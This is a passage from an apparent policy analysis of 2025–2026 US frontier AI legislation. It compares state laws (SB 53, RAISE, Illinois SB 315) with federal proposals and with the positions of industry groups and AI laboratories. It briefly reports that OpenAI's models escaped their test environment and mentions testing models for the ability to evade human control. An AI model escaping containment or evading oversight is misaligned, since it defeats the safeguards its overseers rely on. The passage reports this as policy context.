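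Kudon objected to the cost of audits, which he called an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year need an audit. Kudon answered that as AI grows, "$500 million dollars in revenue is actually not that much money", though a company with that much revenue can still pay an auditor.

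### Copied duties and added ones

The American Innovators Network and NetChoice fought the audits in Illinois's SB 315 much harder than the duties it copied from earlier laws, as expected if compliance costs drove their opposition. A company that already publishes a framework for California can send Illinois nearly the same document, but an audit is new work every year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also fits this pattern. It asked only for amendments to SB 53 once legislators removed that bill's audits, but it opposed SB 315. The Chamber of Progress does not fit, because it opposed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

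Most of those who objected most strongly to the expense would not have to pay it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the bill, will have to hire auditors. The startups in Kudon's coalition will not, unless they grow enormously. If cost alone explained their positions, the laboratories would have opposed the bill and the startups would not have. The laboratories may think the expense worthwhile if the bill binds their competitors, improves their reputations or makes harsher laws less likely. Fear of precedent better explains Kudon's position, since he would tolerate a fixed standard but not a state that adds to it.

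Tactics may also explain some of the difference. By 2026 two large states had enacted the copied duties and Illinois legislators supported them almost unanimously, so a lobbyist had nothing to gain by attacking them. The audits were the only part opponents had a realistic chance of removing. Kudon called the rest "defensible" on the day Pritzker signed the law, when he had nothing to lose by conceding the point. His appeal in May to a common framework for three states is better evidence, because legislators could still change the bill then.

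Some people outside the companies have also come to accept disclosure. In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, where Rinehart works, published a report that called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### California's audit laws and what followed

California returned to audits the same year. Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

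These laws are a weaker test of opponents' motives than SB 315, because they organize the auditing profession without requiring frontier developers to hire auditors. They begin to supply the qualified auditors that NetChoice said were missing in Illinois, so an opponent mainly concerned about that shortage should welcome them. An opponent who simply did not want audits would see them as preparation for a mandate. In the same session, the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, which Newsom signed. It stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 947 regulates how people use AI, so the chamber's resistance to state AI laws is not limited to those on building models.

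California may impose stricter requirements on AI developers. After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which go far beyond SB 53. They would have the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

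Opponents who warned in 2025 that a light law would lead to heavier ones can cite this proposal, which came less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The incidents are a more obvious cause than the law, and California might have reacted just as strongly without it. Illinois supports their case better, because its legislators added audits in May, two months before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face knew about the hack.

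## Whether opponents accept the same duties from Congress

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed, as part of a large budget bill, to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models and systems. The proposal exempted laws that make AI easier to build or use. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, negotiators shortened the ban to five years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July.

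The moratorium on state AI laws would have imposed no new duties on developers in exchange. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The closest thing to a bargain was a Senate committee's rewrite, reported in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, that made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants to states.

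Several opponents of state laws backed the moratorium anyway. NetChoice called the House version "commendable". In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the American Innovators Network coalition promised to mobilize supporters in all 50 states and to work with state lawmakers on model legislation containing "reasonable guardrails", most of which the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future mourned the moratorium's defeat in *After Reconciliation*, saying that preemption would "establish a clear national framework", though this moratorium contained no framework.

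Support for a ban of up to ten years on state AI laws is good evidence that these groups would accept having no rules on frontier models for a long time. A supporter could have hoped that Congress would write federal rules during the ban, but the ban would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to do so.

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a second attempt, in the annual defense bill, also failed. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) says the moratorium fight produced a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without creating a national framework. That consensus did not settle how much the framework would require of developers.

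### Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap

Andreessen Horowitz set out what it wanted in December 2025, in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The firm asked Congress to take the lead in regulating how companies develop models and to leave harmful uses largely to the states. It also proposed a national transparency standard, under which the developer of a base model would disclose five things:

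- who built the model
- when it came out, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the types of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or license

The table compares the roadmap with SB 53 and the two federal proposals that followed it in 2026, a White House framework and a draft bill called the Great American AI Act.

| | SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz, December 2025 | White House, March 2026 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
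|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each model | Yes | Yes, except for less powerful models | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | No | No | Large developers |
| Published risk assessments | Summaries, from large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No | No | Same deadlines as SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | Reports of catastrophic danger or of a breach of the law | No | No | Reports of a breach of federal AI law |
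| Maximum penalty for breaking these duties | $1 million per violation | None named | None named | $1 million per violation, per day |
| Independent audits | No | No | No | Every six months, for large developers |
| State rules on developing models | Not applicable | Congress would take the lead | Barred | Barred for three years |

The roadmap is closer to SB 53 than the firm's earlier fact sheet because it adds intended uses and types of output. It now covers most of what SB 53 requires a smaller frontier developer to publish. But it includes none of the duties that apply only to large developers, and it omits incident reports and whistleblower protection.

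The firm's objection to state authority can't explain these omissions, because Congress would write the law. The cost to startups can't explain them either, because Congress could exempt startups from the heavier duties, as California did. The roadmap itself already uses a threshold to exempt less powerful models.

The firm's First Amendment argument against compelled disclosure, which the roadmap repeats, does apply to Congress, because the amendment binds Congress as well as the states. Someone who thinks requiring a published risk assessment is unconstitutional for this reason objects to the duty itself, whichever government imposes it.

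The roadmap offers a partial substitute for the missing disclosures by suggesting that a federal technical office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. Officials could learn more from these tests than from a company's own summary. However, the roadmap doesn't require developers to hand over their models for testing or specify what should happen if a test finds a dangerous capability.

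The roadmap is more demanding about children. AI services would have to keep out children under 13 unless a parent consented, give parents controls over older children's use, and have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These would be new duties for the kind of companies the firm invests in. The firm therefore does not reject all AI regulation, and the roadmap fits its stated preference for rules on how people use AI. For frontier models, the roadmap proposes a label with basic facts and some government research, which is far less than SB 53 requires.

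Leading the Future, the super PAC that the firm helps fund, has been vaguer. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the super PAC's offshoot, Build American AI, would advertise for federal instead of state regulation. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reports that the resulting $10 million campaign asked for "a uniform national approach to AI". Unless the super PAC names duties it would accept, these calls amount to support for preemption.

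### The White House framework

The White House followed on 20 March with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. According to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), David Sacks prepared it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, days before Sacks's term as a special adviser expired.

The framework recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. It proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" but no safety duties for frontier developers. Under the framework, national security agencies would need enough expertise to understand the most capable models and would plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers.

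In his AI framework, Trump also told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) contrasts this with the office New York created under the RAISE Act. Someone who objected only to New York running such an office would have no reason to rule out a federal one.

Like the Andreessen Horowitz roadmap, the framework was firmer about protecting children. If minors were likely to use an AI service, the framework would have required the service to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Influential Republicans, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, quickly supported the framework (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*).

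On frontier safety, the framework proposed to preempt state laws and put very little in their place. It is the best evidence of what Sacks would accept from Congress. His later attack on Amodei's plan for a federal law is weaker evidence, because that plan was much more demanding than SB 53, and someone could reject it while accepting a duty to publish a safety framework. But Sacks did not recommend that lighter duty when he had the chance.

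### Mythos and the change in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, Bullock writes, the Trump administration had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws. Senior officials then talked about balancing innovation with safety and considered requiring federal approval before a model's release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. In early June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

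The administration went much further on 12 June, when it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Anthropic withdrew the model from all users to avoid breaking the order. The order was far more restrictive than anything in SB 53, and the administration issued it under powers that Congress had not designed for AI models.

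The episode makes later support for federal legislation harder to interpret. A company that had never wanted safety rules might now support a federal statute because it would be more predictable than sudden orders from the Commerce Department. That support would be real, but it would not show that the company had objected to state laws only because states wrote them.

Some opponents of state laws did not want Congress to act either. In May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* accused opponents of AI regulation of disrupting executive orders, seeking sweeping preemption and running down the clock on a federal framework. The charge fits the 2025 moratorium well, but it is too general to show what any particular company or association would accept.

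### The Great American AI Act

A better test came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan, who favored more oversight of AI, wrote that she had decided to support the bill because of Mythos.

The draft would turn most of SB 53's duties into federal law. Bullock found that it copied some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word. Incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The draft would also go beyond SB 53 in three ways:

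- **Audits.** According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether a large developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. In Illinois, auditors check only compliance.
- **Penalties.** Each day of a violation would count separately. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the failure as one violation.
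- **Minimum quality.** The Commerce Department could set standards for the published documents. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms. California can't easily demand more, but the department could.

The draft was less demanding in other respects. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. A startup below that level would have no frontier duties, even if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, whereas SB 53 gives it a few. The draft's whistleblower protection was also narrower, covering reports of violations of federal AI law but not of dangers that break no law.

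In exchange, states would be unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. This would probably displace SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. It might also displace other laws, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and a court could read it broadly. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data. Bullock thought swapping the state safety laws for equivalent federal ones would be reasonable, but he considered this draft harmful on balance because its preemption went further.

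Anyone who objected only to states writing the rules therefore had strong reasons to welcome the draft. It offered the single national standard they had asked for, exempted startups, and overrode more state law than it replaced. The main complication is that it required audits, which California did not. Someone could accept SB 53's duties from Congress and still oppose audits from any government.

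### How the trade associations responded

NetChoice took almost exactly that position. It called the draft "a great start" and "commendable", partly because it created a federal standard. It objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that could expose trade secrets. It did not single out the published safety frameworks for criticism, although it had told Hochul a year earlier that a similar requirement in RAISE violated the First Amendment.

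NetChoice's response is some of the best evidence that an opponent of state laws would accept similar duties from Congress. The evidence is only moderate, because the draft NetChoice welcomed also contained preemption, and the association had earlier praised the 2025 moratorium, which imposed no duties. It seems to have wanted preemption most, and it was prepared to accept disclosure in exchange.

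TechNet was more guarded, saying the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules that avoid a patchwork. When the sponsors introduced a revised bill in July, TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. Neither statement endorsed the bill or objected to a particular duty. In California, by contrast, TechNet had named the reports, deadlines and penalties it wanted to change. It may just have been cautious at the start of a negotiation in Washington, but its statements don't show whether it would accept equivalent federal duties.

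Many of the draft's harshest critics wanted more regulation. The Demand Progress letter called the federal ban on state rules "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping". That was fair of the moratorium but not of this draft, which would have imposed heavier duties on large developers than California does. Three House Democrats declined to support the draft in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". A federal law therefore faced obstacles besides the industry opponents of state laws.

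The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, kept the draft's core requirements for safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July, days after the news that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment. The sponsors had narrowed its preemption of state law. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the bill would now override state rules on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

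This came close to the direct swap that Bullock had wanted, and he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, included his praise and that of other researchers and advocates, but quoted no AI laboratory, venture firm or trade association. Companies sometimes support a bill privately, so their absence proves little, but Trahan would probably have included a public endorsement from one of SB 53's opponents if there had been one.

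### The laboratories

Anthropic has gone furthest in proposing federal duties, but the details of its first attempt disappointed many of its allies. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. Anthropic had publicly supported all three state laws.

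Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. To block a dangerous model, the department would need an order from a federal court, which would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

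Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety. The company had recently lost the use of its own model to a sudden government order, which makes its wish for judicial review understandable but doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. The draft did more than preempt state laws, since it also included mandatory evaluations and provisions on security and on models escaping containment. The following month, Amodei proposed a plan that would require far more than SB 53 does, including a waiting period for much stronger models.

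OpenAI's record is less consistent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the company advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Two years later, when OpenAI asked California to defer to federal rules, Miles Brundage suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills. His suspicion is less convincing now that OpenAI has endorsed audits in Illinois and asked California for a stricter law. Since OpenAI accepts these duties from states, it has little reason to refuse them from Congress.

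OpenAI has been less definite about federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Brockman's signature is notable because he is also one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But standards can be voluntary, and only two months earlier executives of leading AI companies had endorsed a federal policy that favored self-regulation. OpenAI's position would be clearer if it backed a specific bill that included audits and penalties.

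### The bills of December 2026

By the autumn, politicians who had wanted to block state AI laws were proposing federal controls. Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had put forward the 2025 moratorium, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By October the negotiators still seemed far from a deal.

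The administration's position changed just as much. Its March framework had proposed no safety duties for frontier developers. By early December, a White House task force on superintelligence had given those developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. The administration, at least, no longer objects to safety rules on frontier models when it imposes them itself.

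Three main proposals were before Congress in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Lead sponsors | Who evaluates models | Conditions on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
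| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff working inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block release |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte is not formally backing the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

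None of the three would override stronger state laws, so opposition to them is weak evidence of whether someone objects to the duties or only to states imposing them. Someone who wants a single national standard could oppose all three because companies would still have to follow state rules. Someone who would accept SB 53's duties from Congress could still think that licensing or limits on capabilities go too far. The July version of FRONTIER was a fairer test because it combined familiar duties with preemption, but it also required audits. Congress has not yet considered a prominent bill that offers SB 53's duties, and nothing heavier, in exchange for preemption. Andreessen Horowitz or Leading the Future could propose one.
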